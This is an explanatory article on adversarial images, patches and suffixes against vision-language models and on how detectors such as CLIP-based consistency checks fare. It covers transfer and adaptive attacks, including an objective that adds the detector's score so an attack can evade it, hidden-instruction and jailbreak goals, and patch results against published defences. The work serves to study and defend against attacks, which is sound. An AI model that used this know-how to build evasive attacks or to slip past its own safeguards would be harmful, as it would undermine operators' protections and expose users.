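# Detecting adversarial images, patches and suffixes in vision-language models, and what CLIP-style consistency checks can do

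## What are vision-language models, and how are they attacked through images and text?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, someone can upload a picture of a half-empty fridge to a chatbot, ask what to cook, and get a recipe. VLMs also read documents, interpret charts and operate software from screenshots. An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make the model make a mistake or do something its developer tried to prevent. The alteration can be in the image, the text, or both.

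Researchers have proposed many ways to detect these inputs. A popular one checks whether a picture and its words agree, using an image-text encoder such as OpenAI's CLIP or Google's ALIGN. The encoder is a pair of networks that turn pictures and text into vectors in one shared space, where a program can compare them. One complication is that developers often build CLIP, or a closely related model, into the VLMs under attack.

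### From picture to words

Most VLMs have three parts: an image encoder, which turns the picture into a set of vectors; a projection, which converts those vectors into the format that the language model takes as input; and the language model itself, which writes the answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, gave this design its simplest well-known form in a model called LLaVA. The encoder there is CLIP's image network. For an image X it produces a grid of feature vectors Z = g(X), and a single matrix W then maps them to

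H = W · Z

where each vector in H has the same length as the vectors that stand for words inside the language model. The language model (Vicuna, an open chatbot model) processes the image vectors and the word vectors as one sequence and predicts its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first trained only W, on about 595,000 image-caption pairs. For the chatbot version, they then trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images. They never changed the encoder, so LLaVA processes images with an exact copy of CLIP's image encoder, which anyone can download.

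Newer models keep the three parts and add to them. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a VLM from Alibaba whose encoder is SigLIP 2, a later relative of CLIP. A small two-layer network merges each two-by-two block of image features into one token, and extra connections carry features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. The Qwen team first trained the small network alone and then trained all three parts together, so the encoder now differs somewhat from the public version it started as. According to *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026), the field has gradually converged on pairing a pretrained encoder with a pretrained language model.

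The design has two consequences for security. First, a VLM may inherit its encoder's weaknesses along with its strengths, as Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. If a small change to a photo makes CLIP produce the wrong vectors, every later stage of the model works from them. Second, images and text share an input sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in Qwen2.5-VL, image vectors enter the language model's context just as word vectors do. Nothing in that arrangement by itself tells the model to follow instructions only from the user's text and to treat the image as something to examine.

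Some VLMs have no image encoder. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* describes one that uses only a single matrix multiplication, position information and some normalization before passing the image to the language model, which handles the rest of the visual processing. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without encoders at matched scales. Encoder-free models lagged on image tasks throughout the measured range, but the fitted curves predict that they catch up at around 10²² training operations, roughly a thousandth of what a recent flagship model uses.

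A pretrained encoder mostly contributes the ability to recognize how the parts of an image are arranged, including the ability to read. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) tested small models on digits in answers about documents. Access to the image raised accuracy from 62% to 90% with an encoder and by only 2 to 3 points without one. Public encoder-free models of production size have closed much of that gap. Gemma 4 12B contains no copy of CLIP for a CLIP-tuned attack to target, but it would be rash to infer that the model resists attack, since neither of these comparisons was designed to measure resistance.

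### Perturbations, patches and suffixes

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to many pixels at once. For example, a perturbed photo of a beach might still look like a beach to a person, while the model describes a city street. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) illustrates the effect with a single altered image that led several commercial VLMs to describe the same false scene.

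The usual notation writes the original image as x and the change as δ:

x_adv = x + δ, with max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The index i runs over every colour value of every pixel, and the budget ε (epsilon) is the most that any one value may change. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and models usually rescale these to between 0 and 1, so papers quote budgets as fractions of 255. With ε = 8/255, the red, green and blue values of a pixel may each go up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120, for example, must stay between 112 and 128. This is a small change to one pixel, but an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, and the attacker may change all of them. The budget only roughly approximates what people would notice.

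An adversarial patch works the other way round. It changes a small region and puts no limit on how strong the change is there. With a mask m that equals 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and a patch p,

x_adv = (1 − m) · x + m · p

so that everything outside the patch stays as it was. The everyday example is a sticker on a road sign. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recount how researchers used black and white stickers to defeat a road-sign classifier, and how others printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition. Those were older, single-purpose systems. For VLMs, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey published in March 2026, file patches under "discrete triggers" and stress that an attacker can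 make one once and reuse it. They cite a patch by Liu and colleagues (2024) that carried over to several VLMs and several tasks.

An adversarial suffix is a string added to the end of a prompt, chosen by a search procedure because it raises the chance that the model will comply. For example, a chatbot might decline a request, then comply when the user sends it again followed by a line of word fragments and stray punctuation that means nothing to a human reader. This kind of search is harder in text than in images because a pixel value can shift slightly, whereas a token can only be swapped for a different one. Vassilev and colleagues name this discreteness as a main difficulty of attacking language systems.

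Most research on these attacks focuses on images. Jain and colleagues' survey tabulates 65 attack and vulnerability studies, of which 58 involve images or video. The survey excludes studies of text-only models, where most work on suffixes began, so it undercounts that work.

### What the attacker wants

The same altered photo can serve quite different purposes, and four of them need separate names here.

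The least demanding is a *wrong description*. Any error will do, and researchers call such an attack untargeted. If F is the model and L measures how far its output lies from a given text, the attacker looks for the δ within budget that makes L(F(x + δ), y_true) as large as possible. For a *chosen description*, or targeted attack, the attacker picks the false answer in advance and makes L(F(x + δ), y_target) as small as possible. This is a good deal harder, as the results in *SGHA-Attack* (2026) show for three commercial models, all of them now old:

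| Model | Wrong description, ε = 8/255 | Chosen description, ε = 8/255 | Wrong description, ε = 16/255 | Chosen description, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | 20% | 97% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 37% | 8% | 89% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 | 25% | 3% | 67% | 26% |

The larger budget helps a great deal, but it is probably not the only cause of the improvement, because the runs at 16/255 also built the method into another attack framework. Comparing the two goals within each budget is more reliable. At 8/255, the attack made GPT-4o misdescribe three images for every one it made the model describe as the attacker intended.

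A third goal is *obedience to a hidden instruction*, where the model follows a command in the image as though the user had given it. In an experiment summarized by Jain and colleagues, Fu and colleagues (2023) altered images so that a model used its software tools, for instance to manage a calendar, when the user's text had not asked it to. The fourth goal is a *harmful answer*, meaning material that the developer trained the model to refuse to produce. Anything that gets past the refusal counts as a jailbreak. Suffixes are mostly used for this purpose, but perturbed images can also achieve it.

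These goals leave different traces. When the attacker wants a false description, success means that the model's account of the picture no longer fits the picture. A model that obeys a hidden instruction or gives a harmful answer may still describe the picture quite correctly if someone asks. Jain and colleagues sort their 65 studies along similar lines: 20 concern false or distorted output, 21 harmful answers and 14 hijacked instructions. Another 11 concern tampering with training data, a separate problem that arises before any user sends an image. (One study counts twice.)

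Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked. These rates can't be compared directly across attacks with different goals, because the definition of success varies. If the goal is to make the model produce a particular description, its text has to match that description. *PHANTOM* (2026) is a dataset of attacks meant to elicit harmful answers, tested on models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It uses a judge to rate each reply and decide whether the attack worked, so a more lenient judge would produce a higher success rate from the same replies.

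### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target, including its weights, and can calculate exactly how each pixel affects the output. Few outsiders have that access to a commercial model, but Vassilev and colleagues defend assuming it as a way to test against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and look at the replies. Black-box attacks are slower, but recent methods typically succeed against ordinary classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries. Attacks on VLMs often fall between the two, because a developer may combine a public image encoder with a private language model, and the attacker then knows the encoder in detail but not the language model.

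Transfer attacks exploit that overlap. The attacker develops the adversarial image on substitute models, which for VLMs are usually public image encoders, including CLIP. The attacker alters the source image until the encoders assign it nearly the same vectors as a target image, hoping that the unseen model represents images in a similar way. Jia and colleagues match local parts of the two images as well as the overall vectors, and vary exposure and colour balance during the search so that the result depends less on any one encoder.

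Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested the attack on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with and without querying the target model beforehand. It reached success rates of up to 97% with a limited number of queries and up to 93% with none. These are best cases, and an average would be lower. When the attack uses no queries, an operator who watches for suspicious probing has nothing to see until the finished image arrives.

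Most published studies now assume black-box access. In the survey by Jain and colleagues, 36 of the 65 studies do so, while 16 assume white-box access, 4 something in between, and 9 a mixture. The survey counts peer-reviewed papers, so it is weak evidence of what criminals do. The limited evidence on criminals suggests that they put in less effort. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial pages, whose makers had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimization.

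An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the detector, so that it both fools the model and evades the detector. Attackers can do this without white-box access to the model, although Vassilev and colleagues treat adaptive attacks as part of the white-box setting. Someone who has never seen a VLM's weights may know, or guess, that its operator screens images with CLIP, and can then test attacks against a downloaded copy of CLIP. A detection rate measured only on attackers who did not know about the detector is therefore likely to overstate the detector's performance.

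### How to score a detector

Most detectors give each input a suspicion score and flag inputs that score above a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags.

Suppose four attacks score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five clean images score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.55 catches three of the four attacks and wrongly flags one of the five clean images, so the true-positive rate is 75% and the false-positive rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but misses another attack, so the rates fall to 50% and 0%. Lowering it to 0.25 catches every attack but flags three of the five clean images.

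AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that a random attack scores above a random clean input, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The example's four attacks and five clean images form 20 pairs. The attacks at 0.9 and 0.8 each score above all five clean images, the one at 0.6 scores above four, and the one at 0.3 scores above two. The attack therefore scores higher in 16 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 80%.

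A detector with a high AUROC can still be unusable, because attacks are rare among the images people send. If a service receives a million images a day, 100 of them attacks, a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 90 attacks and about 10,000 innocent images. Fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms would be real. For a service of that size, the relevant metric is the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate well under 1%.

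## Why is it hard to tell a perturbed image from a clean one?

An adversarial perturbation can be tiny and still fool a classifier. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) attacked an ordinary image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photos in ten categories. The classifier labelled 94% of clean test photos correctly. Its accuracy fell to 49% when the attack could change each colour value by one step out of 255, to 5% at two steps, and to zero at four.

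One remedy is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked images with their correct labels. This makes the model harder to fool but less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 categories, the ten most robust models averaged 78% accuracy on clean images, 13 percentage points below the best ordinary model.

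Adding a detector looks easier than changing the model. The detector screens images before they reach the model and rejects suspicious ones. It only has to decide whether somebody has tampered with an image, not what the image shows, and for years most researchers thought this was the easier problem.

### The search for a statistical mark

Early detectors were built in the hope that a perturbation leaves some statistical trace, even when a person can't see it. The most direct way to look for one is to train a second classifier to distinguish clean images from perturbed ones.

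Other detectors measure distance in feature space. A network's later layers turn each photo into a vector, and the vectors for truck photos tend to lie close together. If a perturbation makes the network call a frog a truck, the frog photo's vector might still lie at the edge of the truck region, unusually far from the vectors of real trucks in the training data.

A detector can also change the image slightly, such as by blurring or compressing it, and check whether the model's answer changes. The model should still recognize a truck after a little blur, but a perturbation depends on exact pixel values and may stop working when they change.

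Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven recent papers on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They attacked with their own iterative method, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. They measured the size of that change, called the distortion, by Euclidean distance rather than by the largest change to any one value.

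Each detector faced up to three attackers. The first did not know the detector existed. The second knew everything about it, including its parameters. The third knew what kind of detector it was and how the developer had trained it, but had neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

| Kind of detector | Number | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
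| Second classifier | 3 | Two caught about 98% of attacks on digits. On photos, those two needed 40% false positives to catch 70%, and the third caught 81% with 28% false positives | All three failed, at a cost to the attacker of at most about a third more distortion |
| Principal components (how strongly an image uses patterns that are rare in clean data) | 3 | One worked on digits but not photos. Another caught 62% on digits with 37% false positives | Restricting the attacker to the common patterns gave less protection than an ordinary convolutional network with no defence |
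| Comparison with the distribution of clean data | 2 | One could not tell 10,000 attacked photos from clean ones. The other worked on digits but not photos | The second failed on digits too, at nearly twice the distortion |
| Random variation of the network, or blur | 2 | Random variation caught 75% on digits and 95% on photos. Blur undid 80% of the weakest attacks | Random variation failed at about five times the distortion on photos. Blur added no protection |

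Two of these cases explain why Carlini and Wagner concluded that the marks were not intrinsic to adversarial images. The first is the principal-components detector that worked on digits. MNIST digits are centered on a black background, so the pixels near the border are zero in almost every clean image. Nothing in the attack kept those pixels at zero, and it raised them slightly. The detector was in effect checking for a clean black border. Photos have no such border, so the difference disappeared. Even on digits, an attacker could evade the detector by leaving the border pixels unchanged.

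The second is the detector that measured distance from clean data in feature space. In 80% of cases on CIFAR-10, it scored the perturbed image as more typical of its wrong label than the original was of its right one. The attack had moved the frog image well inside the truck region, not just to its edge.

The detectors' original tests had also used weak attacks. The third detector in the table's first row caught 99% of attacks made with simple methods, but only 81% of those made with a stronger one, with 28% false positives. It had largely learned to recognize traces of the simple methods. Keeping the detector's parameters secret did not help much either. Carlini and Wagner trained a substitute on a separate half of the data and made adversarial images against it. Those images fooled the real model and its detector 98% of the time, with only 4% more distortion than the same transfer attack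 needed against an undefended model.

These results are old and come from small images. Carlini and Wagner called random variation the only defence in the set that they had not completely broken, because it made a fully informed attack almost as hard as a transfer attack. Most of the ten failures had a common cause that also applies to detectors not yet built, though they don't prove that every new detector must fail.

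### Adding the detector to the attacker's objective

A detector is a function of the pixels, just as the model is. An attacker who can calculate how each pixel affects the model's answer can usually do the same for the detector's score, and can then adjust the pixels to try to fool both at once.

Without a detector, a targeted attacker only has to make L(F(x + δ), y_target), the gap between the model's output and the chosen answer, as small as the budget allows. Now suppose that a detector gives each image a suspicion score D and flags anything above a threshold τ. The attacker solves a slightly longer problem:

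minimize L(F(x + δ), y_target) + λ · max(D(x + δ) − τ, 0), with max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The second term is zero whenever the detector would accept the image, and it grows as the detector's score rises above the threshold. The weight λ sets the importance of evading the detector relative to fooling the model. Carlini and Wagner's version has the same structure, but it adds the size of the change to the sum instead of capping it at ε.

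The attacker can adjust many thousands of colour values, and the detector adds only one more condition that those values must meet. The attacker can usually meet it in many ways while still making the model give the wrong answer. But a strict enough condition can force a larger and more visible change, which is why Carlini and Wagner reported how much more distortion the attacker needed to evade each detector, as well as whether the attack succeeded.

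Adding a detector does not always force an attacker to distort the image more. One detector relies on a blur that replaces each pixel with the average of a three-by-three square, which is mathematically the same as adding a layer to the front of the network. Carlini and Wagner attacked the blur and the network as a single model and needed no more distortion than they did without the blur.

The detector based on random variation was harder to defeat. It ran the network many times, each time with a different random set of units switched off, and flagged images on which the outputs varied. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with an objective that combined the detector's score with the model's output, but the detector still caught 60% of the attacks. The two quantities varied on very different scales, so no single weight balanced them. They then dropped the score and searched for an image that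 fooled several randomized copies of the network at once, since an image that fools all the copies also gets consistent outputs from them. This worked 98% of the time, so the first result had overstated how well the detector resists attack.

A detector may survive an informed attack because it is strong or because the attack was badly designed. It would help to be able to judge a claimed detection rate without first inventing an attack that breaks the detector.

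### Tramèr's theorem

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that any robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier at half the perturbation budget. Researchers know a good deal about how robust classifiers can be, so they can compare a claim about detection with those results.

In this section, x is a clean image, y is its correct label, and d(x, x̂) is the distance between x and an altered version x̂. For the budgets here, the distance is the largest change to any single colour value, but the theorem allows any metric. A plain classifier f always returns a label. A classifier g that has a detector returns either a label or ⊥, which means it rejects the image.

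The *risk* R(f) or R(g) is the share of clean images that the system gets wrong. For g, rejecting a clean image counts as an error.

The *robust risk* of f at distance ε is the share of images that an attacker with that budget can make it mislabel:

R_adv(f, ε) = Pr[ some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε has f(x̂) ≠ y ]

The *robust risk with detection* of g gives credit for rejecting an altered image, but not for rejecting a clean one:

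R_det(g, ε) = Pr[ g(x) ≠ y, or some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε has g(x̂) equal to neither y nor ⊥ ]

Without the condition on the clean image, a system could score perfectly by rejecting every input. Robust accuracy is one minus the corresponding risk, with or without detection.

By the theorem, if g has risk α and robust risk with detection β at distance ε, then one can use g to build a plain classifier f with risk at most α and robust risk at most β at distance ε/2.

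Given an image x̂, clean or perturbed, f first runs g on it. If g returns a label, f returns the same label. If g rejects x̂, f searches all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that g accepts, and returns g's label for it. If there is no such image, f returns a random label.

To prove that this works, suppose f fails on some photo x, meaning an attacker has found an x̂ within ε/2 of x that f mislabels. This could have happened in three ways.

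1. The system g accepted x̂ and gave it the wrong label. Since x̂ is within ε/2 of x, it is certainly within ε, so g is not robust on x.
2. The system g rejected x̂, and the search found a nearby image x′ that g accepts with the wrong label. By the triangle inequality, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. So x′ is an image within ε of x that g mislabels without rejecting it, and again g is not robust on x.
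3. The system g rejected everything within ε/2 of x̂. The clean photo x is itself within ε/2 of x̂, so g must have rejected x. That counts as a failure too.

Therefore, if f fails on an image at ε/2, g fails on it at ε, so f's robust risk is at most β. On clean images, f returns the same label as g whenever g returns one, so f's ordinary risk is at most α.

If a pixel has a red value of 120 and the budget is 8/255, the attacker on f may move the value by 4 steps, say to 124. The search may then move it another 4, to 128 at most. That is still within 8 steps of the original, the range in which g is guaranteed never to accept an image with a wrong label. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

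A companion theorem shows the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image whenever the classifier gives a different label to anything within ε/2 of it. If x̂ is within ε of a clean image x, their midpoint is within ε/2 of both. The robust classifier labels that midpoint correctly, so if it mislabels x̂, the two labels differ and the detector rejects x̂. However, the detector's accuracy on clean images may fall to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

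### Using the theorem to check a claim

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two imaginary papers about CIFAR-10. One presents a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255, and the other presents a detector with 90% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. The theorem turns the detector into a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, so the two claims are equivalent apart from the computation involved. Yet in 2022 the first would have met immediate suspicion, because the best classifier trained without outside data reached about 79% at 4/255, while the second might have seemed reasonable because detection was supposed to be easier.

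Tramèr then applied this test to 14 published detectors. Many of the papers gave only error rates, so Tramèr used a cautious bound:

robust risk with detection ≤ false-positive rate + share of attacks missed + error rate on clean images

For example, Raghuram and colleagues (2021) paired a detector with a classifier that had 5% error on clean CIFAR-10 photos. The detector missed at most 19% of attacks and flagged at most 20% of clean photos. The three error rates add up to at most 44%, so the claimed robust accuracy was at least 56% at a Euclidean distance of 4. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10% robust accuracy at half that distance. Raghuram and colleagues had tested attacks designed with knowledge of the detector, but the comparison suggests that those attacks were too weak.

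The results claimed for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than any then known, yet none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Most had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that took no account of the detector, and other researchers later broke several of them. Passing the test does not show that a detector's claimed results are true. The results for the two detectors that passed were only modest enough to be compatible with known classifiers.

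Some defences are mathematically proven to withstand any attack within the budget, and their results closely match the factor of two. Tramèr cites a classifier with 39% provable accuracy at 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and a detector with 37% at 8/255.

The standard of comparison has risen since 2022. In Bunzel's comparison, published in July 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier labels 93.6% of clean photos correctly and 75.28% under attack. Amini and colleagues made it by modifying a model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The modification raised accuracy under attack from 73.71%, but it also hides some of the gradient information that attacks rely on, which can make a defence look better than it is. Amini and colleagues therefore designed an attack to get around this, and most of the gain survived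 when they tested it on a smaller model.

The 75.28% is for a budget of 8/255, but Tramèr's example needs the figure at 4/255. That must lie between 75.28% and 93.6%, since a smaller budget gives the attacker fewer options. Before the modification, Amini and colleagues' smaller model scored 84.6% on clean photos, 68.9% at 4/255 and 49.1% at 8/255, so a little under half of the loss came in the first half of the budget. If the record model behaves similarly, it would score around 85% at 4/255.

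That estimate is rough. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that robust accuracy declines at different rates in different models, and that changing the budget changed the rank of nearly every defence in the standard ranking. The record model was also trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, whereas the 79% figure excluded outside data. Even now, the hypothetical 90% detector would probably imply a new record, but by about 5 points instead of 11.

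A claim of 90% robust detection at 16/255 would be much harder to believe. It implies 90% robust classification at 8/255, which is about 15 points above the record and close to the expected limit. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and found that robust accuracy at 8/255 levels off near 90% even with unlimited computation. They then showed people the photos their own model had got wrong, and estimated that people would also classify about 90% of the full set correctly. The attack had changed some photos so much that the original label no longer fitted. The human study had only three participants, all from the research team.

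### What carries over to vision-language models

The classifier in Tramèr's theorem is impractical to run. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, each colour value can take up to nine settings, and a CIFAR-10 photo has 3,072 values, so the number of images to search has more than 2,900 digits. A sceptic could therefore accept the theorem and still argue that a detector might be practical even if no practical classifier matches it.

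The reply succeeds only if a large amount of computation is enough to make a classifier robust. Tramèr doubts this because adversarially trained models can correctly label every attacked photo in their CIFAR-10 training set and still fail on new ones, which suggests that they lack data, not computing power. The question isn't settled in general. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) construct an artificial task in which, under cryptographic assumptions, a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input beats every fixed model. For image classifiers, though, the evidence so far favours Tramèr. Gluch and colleagues cite tests by Croce and colleagues (2022) of image defences that do extra computation at the time of use, none of which outperformed fixed models once the attacks were adapted to them.

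The theorem also concerns labels, whereas a VLM answers in free text. Its most important half still seems to hold if we replace "the correct label" with "any answer that is acceptable for the clean image", since all three cases of the proof still hold. A detector that never let an unacceptable answer through at ε would then yield an impractical VLM that gives acceptable answers at ε/2.

The companion theorem does not carry over to tasks where an image can have several correct answers. It relies on rejecting an image whenever a close neighbour gets a different answer, but "a dog on a beach" and "a puppy by the sea" may both be correct. Gluch and colleagues meet the same obstacle in a separate theorem about whether every task allows either a universal attack or a defence. Their proof for classification depends on each input having a single correct label. They also construct a task with many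 valid answers that allows neither, though this result assumes a somewhat smaller gap in computing power between the two sides than the classification proof does.

Even where the logic holds, the comparison requires a benchmark. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have public rankings of robust accuracy under standard attacks, but free-text answers have no equivalent standard, partly because somebody has to decide which answers are acceptable. The theorem is of little use when the attacker wants a harmful answer, since a model that refuses every request already avoids giving one.

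The test does work when a VLM's task is to choose from a fixed list of labels. Amini and colleagues reached 62% robust accuracy on ImageNet at the standard budget of 4/255. The corresponding budget for a detector is 8/255, which is also common in attacks on VLMs. Suppose a detector flags 1% of clean images and protects a model with 91% accuracy on clean ImageNet photos, the best figure in Bunzel's comparison. If the detector caught more than about 72% of worst-case attacks at 8/255, it would imply a classifier more robust than Amini and colleagues'. A reported detection rate of 95% is therefore more likely to result from testing with attacks that were too weak than from a major discovery.

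The combined objective applies to VLMs without such complications, because F doesn't have to be a classifier. F can be a VLM, y_target a sentence, and D the score from any detector whose gradients the attacker can calculate or approximate. This includes detectors that take the user's question into account, because once the question is fixed, the score depends only on the pixels. If the detector is a public copy of CLIP, the attacker has its exact weights. Adaptive tests of VLM detectors use the same idea. A separate cryptographic result, which Gluch and colleagues cite, limits what efficient filters can do against adversarial text prompts.

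The theorem does not cover patches. Its proof requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual measure of a patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, does not. For example, two small stickers at opposite corners of a photo do not combine into one sticker of twice the size. Tramèr leaves open whether a similar result holds for patches. The combined objective still applies to patches, with the patch's pixels in place of δ.

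## Why are adversarial patches hard to detect even when they are visible?

A person can usually see an adversarial patch because nothing limits how strongly it changes the pixels it covers. But a detector has difficulty telling the patch apart from the stickers, posters and printed shirts in ordinary photos.

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the patch in its general form. In the paper, an image classifier labelled a photo of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker added to the table, the classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

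Earlier physical attacks, such as the spectacle frames, were made for one face or one object. Brown and colleagues wanted a patch that would work in any scene, so they searched for the patch p that maximizes

E [ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here A(p, x, l, t) is the photo x with the patch p pasted at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size, and ŷ is the label the attacker wants. E is the average over many random photos, locations and transformations. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know what the victim's photo will show, and can share one file for others to print. However, a patch that works in any scene on an unseen model has to be much larger than one that only has to work on a known image and a known model.

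Brown and colleagues suggest that patches work because a classifier has to give one label to a photo that may contain several things, so it learns to pick the most salient one. The patch is more salient to the network than any real object. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in at the same size, fooled the classifiers far less often. The researchers also disguised patches as tie-dye patterns, and these kept much of their effect. Many systems run with nobody checking the images, and a person who noticed the patch might take it for art.

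### Cues that patch detectors use

If a patch works by being salient, a detector can search for regions with unusual influence on the model. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) describes one such detector, Themis. It finds dense clusters of strong activations in the network's first layer, covers the matching part of the image, and raises an alarm if the model's output changes.

However, a patch does not have to be the most influential region of an image. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) places patches where the model is sensitive and busy texture hides changes from people, then penalizes visible differences and keeps each pixel's base colour. In about 70% of its attacked images, the point that contributed most to the classifier's label lay outside the patch. People also rarely noticed the patches. In a study of 28 participants with backgrounds in machine learning, the detection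 rate was 4.2%.

Dutta and Zhang made their patches against an undefended classifier and then ran the images through six published defences. The table gives the share of images that the classifier still labelled "toaster" afterwards.

| Defence | How it finds a patch | Brown and colleagues' patch | Dutta and Zhang's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jujutsu | Influential regions | 0% | 99.8% |
| DW | Influential regions | 1.4% | 89.8% |
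| Jedi | Regions with unpredictable pixel values | 46.8% | 78.6% |
| SAC | A network trained to outline patches | 2.7% | 100% |
| DIFFender | An image-generating model | 35.5% | 99.8% |
| DiffPAD | An image-generating model | 33.2% | 98.6% |

These patches lack much of what made the original sticker practical, because each one is made for a single image, covers 14% of it, and requires full access to the classifier. But Dutta and Zhang did not tune them to any of the defences, so an attacker who knew the defence might do even better.

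Texture is another common cue. Optimized patches often look like coloured noise, with sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, and some defences smooth or remove such regions. An attacker can avoid the noisy look by using a generative model to make a patch that resembles an ordinary picture.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences against 13 patch attacks. Most tests used patches that hide people from an object detector, a model that locates and labels objects in an image. They measured average precision, which is higher when the detector finds more of the people with fewer false detections. A noisy patch called T-SEA cut average precision to 37%, and a defence called NAPGuard then recovered 43 points. Two natural-looking patches cut it only to 73% and 71%, and NAPGuard recovered 8 and 3 points. Another defence,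 SAC, recovered 12 points against T-SEA and essentially none against the other two.

The natural-looking patches did less damage, so the defences had less to recover. That explains only part of the gap, because NAPGuard reached about 85% against both kinds of patch after Zheng and colleagues retrained it on a wider range of patches. They also compared the patches' fine detail and found little difference between natural-looking and noisy ones. They think the defences had learned what familiar patches look like, and that the natural-looking ones came from a different distribution. Carlini and Wagner's trained detector failed in a similar way, because it had learned the traces of simple attacks.

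More varied training data helps some defences much more than others. Retraining raised precision with SAC from 4% to 71% on one kind of patch that was not in the new training set. With another defence, Adversarial YOLO, it rose only from 18% to 22%.

A detector can also check whether a region belongs in the scene. The PAD defence searches for regions that differ from their surroundings in content and appearance, then outlines them with a general segmentation model. Comparing regions with text in CLIP's space is a related idea. PAD did better than most defences against the natural-looking patches, recovering 10 and 13 points, but took about 30 seconds per image.

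This cue can mislead because harmless things often look out of place too. A poster looks different from the brick wall behind it, and a logo looks different from the plain shirt it's on. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with printed patches, PAD often misidentified people as patches and removed them. Attackers can also design a patch to suit its location. *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) proposes patches that look like real scrawls and match their surroundings.

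### Attackers who know the detector

Zheng and colleagues also attacked the defences with full knowledge of how they work. They easily bypassed SAC. They also easily bypassed a defence that removes regions with sharp pixel changes, because the attacker could favour smooth patches during the search. PAD remained largely effective, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to its complex segmentation model, which makes it hard for the attacker to calculate which pixel changes would help.

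That is a weak reason to trust PAD. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on random variation also ran into an optimization problem, but their second attack avoided it. PAD may be robust, or nobody may have designed the right attack yet.

Zheng and colleagues give a better explanation of why Jedi and another defence, Z-Mask, resist attack. Jedi measures how unpredictable pixel values are, and Z-Mask measures excessive activation inside the network. Patches may need these properties to work, so an attacker who suppresses them would weaken the patch. However, Dutta and Zhang's results count against this explanation for Jedi, because their patches got past it 79% of the time on a classifier without any tuning.

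Byrd Victorica and colleagues tried a different way to make evasion harder with their detector, SpaNN. Most detectors flag a region when some measurement exceeds a fixed threshold, so an attacker can try to stay just below it. SpaNN applies 20 thresholds to the first layer's activations and records how many clusters remain at each one, how spread out they are, and how many units are active. A small network then classifies the resulting curves. To evade detection, an attacker has to make the patched image's curves resemble a clean image's across all the thresholds.

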